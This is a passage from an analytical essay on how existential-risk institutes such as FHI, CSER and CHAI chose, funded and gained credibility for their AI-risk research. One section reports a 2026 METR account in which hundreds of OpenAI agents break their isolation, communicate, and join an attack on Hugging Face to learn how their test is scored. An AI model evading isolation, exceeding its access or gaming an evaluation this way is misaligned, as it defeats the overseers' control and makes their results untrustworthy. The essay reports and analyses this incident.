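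The race model treats the number of teams as known, but in 2013 nobody had a good count. Baum published one for GCRI in 2017. Using public sources, he found 45 projects in 30 countries that were trying to build AGI. Most belonged to companies or universities, few had visible connections to the military, and most did no active work on safety. In 2020, McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum published a second survey, which found 72 projects in 37 countries.

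The surveys gave policymakers a list of projects to contact, and suggested that an agreement among governments would have to cover companies. They also show the danger of taking the race model too literally. With 45 equal teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, the formula gives a 98 per cent chance of disaster even when no team knows any team's capability. But most of the projects were small and had little chance of coming first, so there were far fewer serious competitors. The rise from 45 to 72 projects may also be partly due to a more thorough search, and neither survey could count projects that had stayed secret.

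### From research grants to campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began by trying to increase research. In 2015 it used a donation from Elon Musk to give about $7 million to 37 projects, most of them on technical or policy questions about safe AI. That year it also organised public statements, including a letter against autonomous weapons. Participants at its 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI, including one that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Later that year FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of small drones kill students and politicians.

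The Future of Life Institute's demands became more confrontational as AI improved. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, it wanted governments to impose the pause. In an October 2025 statement, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support.

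FLI still made grants, including the one for CSER's director, but an open letter could address all the laboratories and their governments at once. No laboratory wants to stop alone, for the reason Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described, so a campaign has to persuade all of them together or persuade governments to make them stop. The leading laboratories did not pause in 2023. FHI and CSER had mostly tried to influence companies by working with their staff, which got the companies to listen but made it awkward to demand that they stop. FLI was freer to make that demand because it had no university's reputation to protect and, after a very large cryptocurrency donation in 2021, little need for new donors.

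## Did these differences decide which AI risks were studied?

The institutes gave much of their attention to AI, and they studied machines that escape human control far more than lost jobs or harm to users. Their differences in staff and definitions help explain which AI problems each one chose, but explain less well why AI became so prominent across the field. Shared donors, progress in machine learning and the lack of an older discipline devoted to the subject also contributed to that prominence.

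### How donors ranked the problems

Beard and Torres trace part of the pattern to the way effective altruists choose causes. The usual method, which Open Philanthropy first developed, rates a problem by its importance, its neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and its tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). Suppose a donor with $1 million compares two problems, using these invented numbers:

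| | Controlling advanced AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 100 | 500 |
| Money already spent each year | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Increase from the donor's $1 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of the problem this would solve | 1% | 0.01% |
| Value of the donation | 1 | 0.05 |

The donor assumes that the two problems are equally tractable, with a 10 per cent increase in spending solving 1 per cent of either. Climate change is five times as important in this example, but the donation does 20 times as much good in AI because much less is already spent on it.

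According to Beard and Torres, many longtermists came to favour the "control problem" of building a superintelligence whose values match ours because it seemed tractable and far fewer people were working on it than on nuclear security or climate change. They didn't necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Effective altruists also judged that the worst biological risks needed more money.

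AI control's advantage shrinks as donors fund it. If spending on it in the example rises to $200 million a year, the two donations do equal good, and above that the climate change donation does more. Someone who applied the method mechanically would therefore have switched to other causes as AI safety funding grew. Open Philanthropy was still recommending large grants for AI work in 2025, so its staff presumably thought the problem had become more important or more tractable, or was still badly neglected.

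Slow, messy risks do worse than extinction risks on importance and tractability. Many of them are neglected too, so neglectedness can't explain why they attracted so little money. A donor who measures importance by the loss of a vast future will rank extinction far above a long decline that people survive. It is also hard to say what $1 million would achieve against soil erosion, which has many causes in many countries, whereas the same sum would pay several researchers to work on a well-defined technical problem.

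Beard and Torres describe an alternative that replaces the single rating for importance with three: how widely and for how long a problem would affect people, how soon it would arrive, and whether civilisation can avoid facing it. On this test, climate change ranks above self-replicating nanobots, which may never exist. In 2020, they thought the test favoured environmental and political problems over more speculative ones. AI would score much higher for urgency now than it did then, so the test doesn't permanently favour the slower risks.

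The order of events also limits how much the ranking method can explain. In 2002, before effective altruism existed, Bostrom put badly programmed superintelligence fourth on his list of possible causes of extinction. FHI hired its first technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when most of its money came from the Oxford Martin School. Open Philanthropy's general support came years later. The method gave donors a reason to expand work that FHI had already chosen. It probably made more difference at CHAI, whose launch depended on Open Philanthropy.

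### Sexy and unsexy risks

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who campaigns on population growth, offers a less flattering explanation. In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019), she divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. In the passages that Beard and Torres quote, sexy risks have three features. They are neat, meaning it is easy to tell which disciplines should study them. They strike suddenly, within a few hours to a few years, and they come from technology, which lets people feel pleased with human cleverness even as they worry about it.

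Unsexy risks span disciplines and build up so slowly that people stop noticing them. They come from ordinary behaviour, such as having children and earning a living, and from resistance to rules that would restrain it. Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, but she also lists topsoil loss, overfishing and mass unemployment.

AI as a whole usually counts as a sexy risk, but the same contrast applies to different dangers within it:

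| | A superintelligence seizes control | People gradually lose their work to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who would study it | Mainly computer scientists and philosophers | Economists, lawyers, psychologists and others who seldom work together |
| How fast it happens | Hours to a few years | Years or decades, with each year only slightly worse than the last |
| Main cause | A technical breakthrough | Thousands of separate decisions to save money |

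The second column doesn't fit her scheme perfectly, since AI is a technology no matter who decides to use it, but it does describe a problem that would be awkward for most of these institutes to study. FHI's philosophers and CHAI's computer scientists could start work on the first scenario with the staff they had. They would have needed labour economists to study the second, and would have competed with economics departments that had studied automation for decades.

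Kuhlemann attributes the neglect of "unsexy" risks to their complexity, cognitive biases and a failure of imagination. In a talk at a 2018 Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk, she says that they may be far more urgent than some or all of the "sexy" ones. CSER, one of the main institutes, published the recording, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), so people there had heard the criticism early.

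Some of the disagreement is about values and has little to do with bias. Kuhlemann thinks extinction would be bad because of its effect on living people, and gives no weight to future lives that would never begin. On that view, a disaster that kills half of humanity is about half as bad as one that kills everyone, and a likely disaster of moderate size can easily outrank an unlikely extinction. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning about future generations could consider all her evidence, correct for every bias, and still work on superintelligence.

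Researchers eventually described an unsexy route to an AI catastrophe. The preprint of *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, a review of the field's publications by Jehn and colleagues, cites a 2024 paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh on "accumulative" risk, in which AI gradually weakens many parts of society until they collapse beyond repair. Her argument resembles what the Copenhagen disaster scholars said about fragile societies in 2018, but it came long after the theory of superintelligent takeover.

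### What researchers published

The final version of that review, *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), is the best evidence of what the field produced. For the review, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They used software to cluster documents that cite the same works, assuming that papers with similar reference lists are usually about similar things. After removing unconnected documents and irrelevant clusters, such as one on the threat an illness poses to a single patient, they had 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

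The field's output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI accounts for around a quarter of the documents in a typical year, and climate change for slightly less. Other clusters cover pandemics, food security, governance, biotechnology, transhumanism, the management of risk, how people reason about risk, and the field's foundations. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Priorities look quite different outside the field. Jehn and colleagues cite a search of the United Nations' digital library in which nuclear war made up 69 per cent of all mentions of existential hazards.

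They suspect that nuclear war and ecosystem collapse are missing because each already had a large research community before anyone used the term "existential risk". Those researchers had their own journals and didn't need a new label. AI risk had no such community, so research on it developed within the existential risk field. This explanation does not depend on researchers having formally ranked causes or favoured exciting dangers.

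Many of the most prolific authors worked at GCRI, CSER, FHI or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Baum of GCRI and David Denkenberger of ALLFED published the most. But food security and foundations were the only clusters in which a small group wrote most of the documents. A much wider range of authors wrote the AI documents, so the institutes can't have controlled that literature simply by writing most of it.

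These differences had more influence over the concepts used in AI risk research than over which risks were studied. The AI cluster shares unusually many references with the foundations cluster, which contains Bostrom's papers on existential risk and the CSER classification by Avin and his co-authors. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the most cited of the field's best-known works. But an author who cites Bostrom's definition may be writing about something Bostrom never considered.

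Most of the AI documents concern existential risk, usually extinction, but a substantial minority deal with nearer problems such as malfunctions, malicious attacks and the use of AI in government decisions. A few dispute the whole case for treating AI as an existential risk. Working closely with FHI evidently didn't commit people to its conclusions. Vincent Müller, who had run the 2012–2013 survey of experts with Bostrom, later co-wrote a critique of the argument that AI is an existential risk, and Milan Ćirković, another of Bostrom's co-authors, also wrote a sceptical paper.

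The review has two large gaps. It leaves out research that doesn't use the field's vocabulary, so a study of chatbots and unemployment would appear only if it mentioned existential or global catastrophic risk. It also misses most technical work on AI safety, which researchers often post on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier study that found only a small fraction of this work in ordinary academic outlets. The true share of effort that went into AI, and especially into the control problem, was therefore probably well above a quarter.

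OpenAlex also records universities, not the centres within them, so these figures don't allow a direct comparison of FHI's output with GPI's. The review also comes from inside the field. Three of its nine authors were at CSER and two at ALLFED, Open Philanthropy funded the lead author, and Baum and Denkenberger commented on drafts. However, the team published their data and code. They conclude that the field is growing fast and firmly established, but they also criticise it for neglecting nuclear war and ecosystem collapse and for its isolation from other research.

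### Where the staff went

People who left the institutes kept the same interests. Several from FHI went to AI companies. Dafoe, who had set up FHI's governance team, joined DeepMind, and Brundage went to OpenAI. Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who worked at FHI early in his career, later helped lead alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

Others went into government or started new organisations. Jade Leung moved from FHI's governance team to OpenAI, then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Jess Whittlestone left Cambridge for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises governments on extreme risks. Owain Evans, who had worked on the 2016 survey of AI researchers, founded Truthful AI, a Berkeley research group that studies how language models deceive people and develop harmful behaviour. GovAI is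 the clearest case, because almost a whole team left FHI together and continued to work on the same subject.

Researchers' moves from the institutes to AI companies probably did more than citations to spread the institutes' ideas, because someone inside a company can help decide which tests it runs before releasing a model. But a job title doesn't show that a person changed a decision. The mixed authorship of the 2018 report on malicious use suggests that the companies may have hired people who already agreed with them. A few successful careers also don't show what happened to everyone else, including the researchers who left the subject.

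Researchers' careers also make it harder to credit a single institute. Before joining OpenAI, Brundage wrote with CSER's Avin, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked at both FHI and CSER. If a company adopts a policy that one of them supported, the policy may draw on work by people at Oxford, Cambridge and the company itself.

### Would AI have dominated anyway?

Progress in machine learning is the most obvious alternative explanation. As AI systems improved, more people would have worried about them even without Bostrom's book. Events can redirect this field quickly. Jehn and colleagues found that the number of new documents on pandemics rose in 2020 while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed the same, probably because researchers had turned to COVID-19.

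AI's share of the publications had no comparable jump. Machine learning improved enormously after 2010, but the clusters' relative sizes stayed fairly similar because work on climate change, food and other subjects also grew. This suggests that early interest in AI, much of it from people close to FHI, had already given the subject a large place in the field. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the search ended in mid-2024 and missed most of the technical work, where a surge would be most likely.

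Shared donors explain the amount of AI research better than they explain its content. Open Philanthropy supported both FHI and CHAI, but FHI's governance team wrote about China and corporate profits while CHAI's researchers proved theorems about off-switches. Future of Life Institute grants paid CSER's director and some of FHI's AI researchers, who did very different work. If donors had dictated the questions, institutes with the same donors should have resembled one another more. Each institute's disciplines explain these differences much better than its donors do.

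Researchers moved freely between institutes, which weakens even that conclusion a little. Armstrong worked on corrigibility with MIRI and on interruption with DeepMind, so his co-authors may have influenced his choice of problem as much as FHI did. The safest view is that the institutes' early members and donors together made AI prominent, and that the skills of the people each institute hired largely determined which AI problems it studied.

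### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

By 2026, some of the early agendas could be compared with real events. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described one such event in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reported that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring a test they were taking.

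To pass a test, these agents sought information and access that nobody had given them, which fits the general pattern Bostrom predicted in his theory of instrumental convergence. A 2023 review of the evidence, cited by Jehn and colleagues, had found no actual examples of power-seeking AI. The agents weren't superintelligent and didn't need a lifelong goal, so the theory applied to more limited systems than those Bostrom mostly wrote about.

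The incident fits less well with CHAI's approach, which relies on a machine's uncertainty about human wishes to make it defer. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. More uncertainty would not obviously have stopped them, because they already knew enough about those wishes to hold back. CHAI's researchers could fairly reply that nobody had built these agents solely to satisfy human preferences.

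None of the best-known early models described hundreds of machines working together. The off-switch game has one robot and one person, and the teams in FHI's race model are groups of human developers. In July some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the rest, which one would not expect of a machine that pursues only its own score. A 2020 overview by Andrew Critch and David Krueger covered research on settings with several AI systems, but such work was less prominent.

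A researcher who used CSER's classification would instead have asked which systems the agents shared, how problems could spread between them, and why OpenAI's safeguards failed. Those questions are useful for preventing a similar incident, but the classification gave no particular reason to expect that agents would try to cheat.

METR's account is good evidence, but incomplete. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the report. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

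### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Human attackers were also using AI more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing what attackers want.

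FHI and CSER's joint 2018 report on malicious use predicted this more directly than any other early work from the institutes, warning of cheaper and more widespread attacks. It also predicted that AI would make new kinds of attack possible, but this episode does not support that prediction, since the NCSC said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

The 2018 paper covered only the following five years, and the rise that the NCSC described came after eight years. The paper also suggested limiting what researchers release. According to Martin, the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One company's caution achieves little once attackers can get a capable model elsewhere, a competition problem much like the one in FHI's race model.

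It is easy to find an old prediction that matches a new event and forget the ones that failed. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology as the most probable cause of sudden extinction, and it has caused no catastrophe since. The successful AI predictions deserve some credit because they described how something would go wrong, not just that it would. Even so, two events are too few to show that either institute was generally better at prediction.

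### What they left out

The agenda always included some work on employment. FHI shared a programme with Frey and Osborne, who estimated how many jobs were at risk from automation, and the windfall clause would have helped people who lost their jobs. In both cases, the effect on workers was secondary to the project's main subject. GovAI's detailed study of which American workers could cope with job loss came only in 2026, well after the team had left FHI.

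Concentration of power is a stranger omission, because it could be an existential risk by Bostrom's own definition. He listed a small group's control of the first superintelligence among possible disasters in 2002, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of the danger in 2018. But none of the institutes' best-known work analyses it in as much detail as safety in the race model or shutdown in the off-switch game. The subject needs political scientists, lawyers and historians, and FHI hired few of them before 2017. It is also awkward to study while working closely with the companies that might gain the power.

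Harm to individual users received the least attention. If a chatbot gives a distressed person dangerous advice, the result may be fatal, but it is neither global nor a threat to humanity's potential, so FHI had no reason to study it. CSER had little more reason, because such advice doesn't disable a critical system. The Leverhulme Centre's remit was wide enough to include such cases. The other institutes gave them little attention because they had all decided to study only dangers on a world scale, and hiring different people would not have changed that.

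## Why did some institutes seem more credible than others?

The institutes had to earn a hearing before their choice of problems could matter much. They faced four audiences, each with its own standards.

| Audience | What earned credibility | Institutes that had most of it | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Papers in respected journals, using accepted methods | GPI | Publications, later jobs, colleagues' opinions |
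| AI researchers | Theorems, experiments and well-known computer scientists | CHAI | Conference papers, joint work with companies, surveys |
| Governments | A famous university and advice that officials could use | FHI and CSER | Invitations, official reports, testimonials |
| The public | Striking ideas and famous supporters | FHI, later the Future of Life Institute | Sales, views, press coverage |

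The evidence of credibility is weakest for the public, because a book's sales don't show that it convinced anyone. When a journal accepts a paper, at least a few experts have read it closely.

### How CSER used Cambridge's name

The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) discussed their reputation openly. Price once told Rees that some of the topics they wanted to study were seen as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) says they decided that CSER could be a "reputational counterweight", using the standing of Cambridge and of its supporters to make neglected risks respectable. CSER still quotes the founders' aim of drawing on "the reputation built on [Cambridge's] past and present scientific pre-eminence".

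Rees was Astronomer Royal and Price held a chair named after Bertrand Russell. They also recruited Stephen Hawking as an adviser to CSER. Price told Hebden (2015), in an interview in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that they had deliberately chosen extremely well-respected advisers "to counter any perception of flakiness". CSER had its advisers before its first postdoctoral researchers, so its early credibility can't have rested on its research.

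The founders had good reason to worry. In February 2012 Price arranged for Tallinn to lecture on AI risk at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Price (2024) recalls in *Calling Attention to Elephants* that some of the centre's staff feared the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series.

### Reputation traps

Price explains such reactions with his idea of a reputation trap, in which respectable people avoid a subject because other respectable people avoid it. His main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced heat from a nuclear reaction near room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and scientists came to treat the whole subject as pseudoscience.

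From then on, Price argues, the reasoning was circular. Scientists ignored new results because they "knew" that cold fusion was pseudoscience, and they knew this because early attempts to repeat it had failed. But a failed replication is provisional, so a later success ought to interest people. Anyone who took a second look risked their reputation, so few qualified people did.

Price accepts that these traps are often useful, because they stop scientists from wasting time on bad ideas. He objects to them when wrongly dismissing an idea would do great harm and investigating it would take few resources. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren faced ridicule for claiming that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel prize. Patients presumably waited longer for better treatment as a result. If scientists had instead dismissed a warning about a new way for a pandemic to start, millions of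 people might have died.

Cold fusion is an awkward example for Price, however. In 2011 he bet a physicist friend a dinner on two surprising claims from Italy. A team of respected physicists said they had detected particles moving faster than light, and Andrea Rossi, an engineer with a chequered past, said he had built a working cold fusion reactor. The friend trusted the physicists' reputation, while Price thought Rossi's claim conflicted less with known physics.

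A badly tightened cable had made the particles seem faster than they were. Rossi's claim did better for a while, and in 2015 Price wrote that fraud or a large measurement error seemed increasingly unlikely. But Rossi's backers then refused to pay him an $89 million success fee, and he sued them and settled. Price saw a demonstration in Stockholm in 2017 and came away without much confidence in it. Reputation had been a fairly good guide to Rossi's claim but a poor one to the claim about the particles. Under the terms of the bet, they would split the bill if both claims were false, which now looks like the right result.

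A later episode supports Price better. Google paid several major laboratories to re-examine cold fusion. Their results, published in *Nature* in 2019, were mainly negative, but Price reports that laboratories could now work on the subject openly and that an American government agency gave research teams $10 million. A respected organisation had made the subject safer to study without showing that cold fusion was real. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2025) still uses it as a case study of how scientists exclude ideas.

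It is harder to tell whether CSER did the same for AI risk. In 2015 Price told Hebden that the subject had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". *Superintelligence* was also published in those two years, and several leading figures in AI issued public warnings. By 2024 Price was more cautious, writing that CSER's work may have played some part but that it would be difficult to separate the causes.

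Another weakness of relying on a university's reputation is that Cambridge's name would help a bad idea as much as a good one. Price asked whether science could avoid harmful traps without "opening the floodgates", and said he wasn't sure.

### How people received *Superintelligence*

FHI relied more on its ideas than on Oxford's name for credibility. Many of those ideas met with "sneers of derision" at first, according to Sandberg. Bostrom's book changed this for some audiences. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it, and Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Ough reports that the philosopher Derek Parfit considered it an important work. These readers were influential, but only Parfit was an academic, and none was an AI researcher.

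AI researchers were more divided. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit, or that a large increase in it would bring an equally large increase in power.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom had defined it. Of the 80 who replied, 7.5 per cent expected it within 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it later and 25 per cent thought it would never happen. Etzioni concluded that the experts didn't see superintelligence as a threat. Dafoe, who was soon to join FHI, and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expects a dangerous technology in 40 years can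 still want to prepare for it now.

FHI's staff published at AI conferences partly to win over sceptical researchers. A conference reviewer could check a proof about how a robot learns from interruptions without having a view on superintelligence. FHI could also point to its co-authors, such as DeepMind's Orseau, who said after his paper with Armstrong that the two organisations would work together again.

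Sandberg believes that these papers helped to establish technical AI safety as a credible field. Later surveys found that many AI researchers gave extinction a probability high enough to worry about, but the surveys don't show who persuaded them. CHAI had less persuading to do because many of the people it wanted to reach had learned AI from Russell's textbook.

FHI found academics outside AI harder to win over. An academic from another department told Ough that Oxford's philosophers seemed to have little regard for the institute. But in a submission to a national research assessment, the University of Oxford named FHI among five centres that accounted for a very significant part of its philosophers' influence outside academia.

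Some academics doubted the field's methods. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that its simple, threat-based models and its reliance on expected value depart from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. This criticism applied less to CSER because its researchers had borrowed from those fields.

### The universities' impact case studies

Some of the most detailed claims about the institutes' influence come from the Research Excellence Framework, which RAND Europe (2023) describes as an expert review of research at British universities. Each university submits case studies of how its research has changed something outside academia. The results help decide how much public money it receives, so it has good reason to present its influence as strongly as the evidence allows.

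The University of Oxford submitted the case study *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* to the UK's Research Excellence Framework in 2014. In 2021, Cambridge submitted a case study on CSER, and Oxford submitted one on FHI, titled *AI*.

| Case study | Main successes claimed | Main testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2014 | Advisory roles, lectures and press coverage | A BBC correspondent |
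| Cambridge, 2021 | A parliamentary group, a draft bill and changes in how AI companies publish | Mostly people from partner organisations |
| Oxford, 2021 | Readers, recommendations by parliamentary committees and new funding for AI safety | Open Philanthropy |

The strongest claim in the Cambridge document concerns Parliament. In 2018, Natalie Jones and her co-authors recommended that MPs and peers set up an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. CSER's researchers then created one with politicians from several parties. The group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without CSER's research. The coordinator was well placed to know, but CSER had hosted the group's secretariat in its first year. The group's co-chair, Lord Bird, said CSER had made his campaign for a Future Generations Bill possible. These statements are good evidence that CSER caused the group to form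 and a bill to be drafted, but they aren't evidence that any government took a different decision.

Other claims are less well supported. The University of Cambridge says that CSER had a significant influence on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, but the supporting document is a copy of the advice CSER sent, which does not show whether the Commission followed it. The university's case study also includes Dasgupta's work at the Vatican, which partly informed the Pope's 2015 letter on the environment. Dasgupta, an economist who chaired CSER, helped to organise the workshop behind the letter in May 2014, over a year before the centre had any postdoctoral researchers. Yet the case study, which was submitted under philosophy, attributes all the impact it describes to research by CSER's philosophers.

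Cambridge lists six testimonials. Two come from the parliamentary group, two from organisations that had worked with CSER, and one from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had also co-founded. The sixth, from a professor in Finland, supports the claim that CSER inspired the Finnish government to commission a report on existential risk. Sandberg lists the same report as one product of a workshop that FHI had joined. Cambridge and Oxford also both claim credit for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

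The University of Oxford says that *Superintelligence* sold more than 250,000 copies and reached over 7 million people. The second figure equals the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk on two websites (4.8 million and 2.2 million), so it includes repeat viewings and doesn't measure how many people read the book.

Parliamentary reports are better evidence of Oxford's credibility, because the committees wrote them. After hearing from Cotton-Barratt in 2016, a House of Commons committee recommended a standing commission on AI. After hearing from Bostrom in 2017, a House of Lords committee recommended that funders make AI researchers show that they had thought about misuse. But it also wanted more money for doctoral places in AI, which many universities would have asked for anyway. A third group of parliamentarians cited Dafoe for the view that AI is both a national and an international issue,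 which it would probably have concluded without FHI.

The most convincing evidence of a changed mind is a 2016 statement by the head of Open Philanthropy, who named *Superintelligence* among his reasons for taking AI risk more seriously. By the time of the case study, the foundation had committed about $115 million to work on AI risk. It also praised FHI to the assessors, but by then it had an interest in defending its funding choices. The 2016 statement is harder to dismiss because he wrote it before the foundation made its large grants to FHI.

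A case study can show that a meeting happened, that a report cited someone, or that a named person credited an institute. It can't show what would have happened without the institute, and universities have no reason to include officials who listened but didn't act.

### The dispute with *Nature*

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called narratives about existential risk fearmongering, and argued that they distracted from present harms and helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

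Price and Connelly (2023) replied the next month in *Nature and the Machines*, when Connelly was CSER's new director. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Their more serious complaint was that the editors had ignored a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. *Nature* printed a letter from them, and Price developed the argument alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

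Price compares the case with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose explosion in 1986 killed seven people. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, but engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that made the rocket's seals warned that the seals might fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them. With AI the possible loss is eight billion people, so Price suggests a much stricter standard, taken from commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights.

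By that standard, the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 38,000 times too high. The comparison is rough, since one figure is for a single flight and the other for most of a century, but no reasonable adjustment would bring them close.

The obvious objection to Price's principle is that it would admit any claim that is frightening enough. Suppose a $10 million study would prevent a disaster costing $100 trillion, if the danger is real. The study is worth paying for if the danger has more than a one in 10 million chance of being real. If somebody else warned of a disaster a thousand times as bad, the required chance would fall to one in 10 billion. Anyone could get attention by claiming higher stakes, as the stranger does in Pascal's mugging.

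Price answers that decision makers should rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are in any case far from tiny. The second answer is stronger, but it also makes his principle less necessary, because nobody needs an unusually low bar to take even a 1 per cent chance of extinction seriously.

His first answer is hard to reconcile with his views on cold fusion. He complains there that scientists used reputation to decide what deserved a hearing, but his answer needs something very like reputation to keep out the cranks. He could reply that expertise is different from reputation, but in practice a journalist or a minister often has little except reputation to go on. He also holds that experts who dismiss a risk should meet a higher standard of proof than those who warn of one, because a mistaken dismissal does more harm.

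A low bar for taking a risk seriously is reasonable when deciding whether to study it, but less helpful when precautions could also do great harm. In 2015 CSER hosted a debate on experiments that make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch calculated that each laboratory doing such work for a year would cause at least 2,000 deaths on average, because a very unlikely accident could kill more than a billion people. He told Hebden that the research would be too dangerous even if his estimate were off by a factor of 1,000. The biologist Derek Smith answered that without the research nobody would know how to prepare for a natural pandemic. Both men were warning of a catastrophe, so both could appeal to a low bar.

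AI presents the same difficulty, since people can cite the risk of extinction to argue for halting its development, or the diseases it might cure to argue for continuing. Price's principle is a good reason for *Nature*'s editors not to dismiss the subject, particularly since they offered no comparable body of expertise on the other side. But it doesn't establish what governments should do, or refute the editors' point about technology companies, which could be true even if the danger is real.

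### FTX, an old email and the charge of ideology

FHI's reputation was damaged twice within a few months, once through its connection to Sam Bankman-Fried. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, he had promised enormous donations to longtermist causes. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022, people from FHI and the charities that shared its building were constantly travelling to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his giving. Ord was apparently one of the few who were reluctant. FTX collapsed later that year, and a jury eventually convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Nobody has shown that FHI's researchers knew about the fraud, but they belonged to a movement that prided itself on careful judgement and had trusted him.

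In January 2023 Bostrom learned that an email he had written in 1996, aged 23, was about to become public. He had sent it to an online group of transhumanists during a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. He wrote that he believed black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how he expected others to hear the claim. Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology in which he repudiated it and said he had also apologised within a day of sending it.

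Some readers thought the apology made things worse. Bostrom attributed some differences in cognitive ability to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, but said that whether genes also contributed was outside his expertise. A former member of FHI told Ough this was insensitive. Oxford suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August 2023 a representative told him that the university did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues or work for FHI, which was already under a hiring freeze and closed in 2024.

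Torres, who later co-wrote the history of the field with Beard, had found the email and regarded it as evidence that eugenics was among the motives for longtermism. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru grouped seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL and traced their ideas back to early twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that this ideology drives the race to build AGI, and that people who warn about extinction share it with people who promise utopia. They also argued that developers should build systems for well-defined tasks, because nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

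James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and said that it ignored left-wing transhumanists. Hughes was not neutral, since he and Bostrom had co-founded an institute on the ethics of technology. But they identified a real weakness in the argument. Many people accept one of the seven movements and reject others, and the history of an idea doesn't show that it is false. Russell's theorems about off-switches, for example, would be equally sound whatever motives longtermists had.

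The criticism applies more strongly to definitions of existential risk that depend on someone's picture of an ideal future, which Cremer and Kemp also criticised. Their experience suggests that an institute that had escaped a reputation trap could still help create one for critics inside the field. They reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over their 2021 paper, including over whether it would put off donors.

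In March 2024 a group led from Cambridge published a statement of values with 27 signatories (CSER, 2024). They recalled that eminent academics had once warned of mass famine and human "degeneration", and that the resulting campaigns had done tremendous harm to people judged unfit to have children. They asked researchers to be open about their evidence, to let everyone have a say in how society responds to a threat, and not to neglect present injustice. They didn't name Bostrom, effective altruism or longtermism, but the passage on degeneration reads like an answer to the charge of eugenics.

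Rees, Price, Tallinn, Connelly and Kemp all signed the text, as did Ord from Oxford. Bostrom did not sign. It is encouraging that Ord and one of his sharpest critics could agree on it, though its generality may have helped. For instance, it sets no rules about donors or funding, or about what should happen when the public and the experts disagree. The signatories all signed as individuals, so the text committed no institute to anything.

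### Why governments became interested

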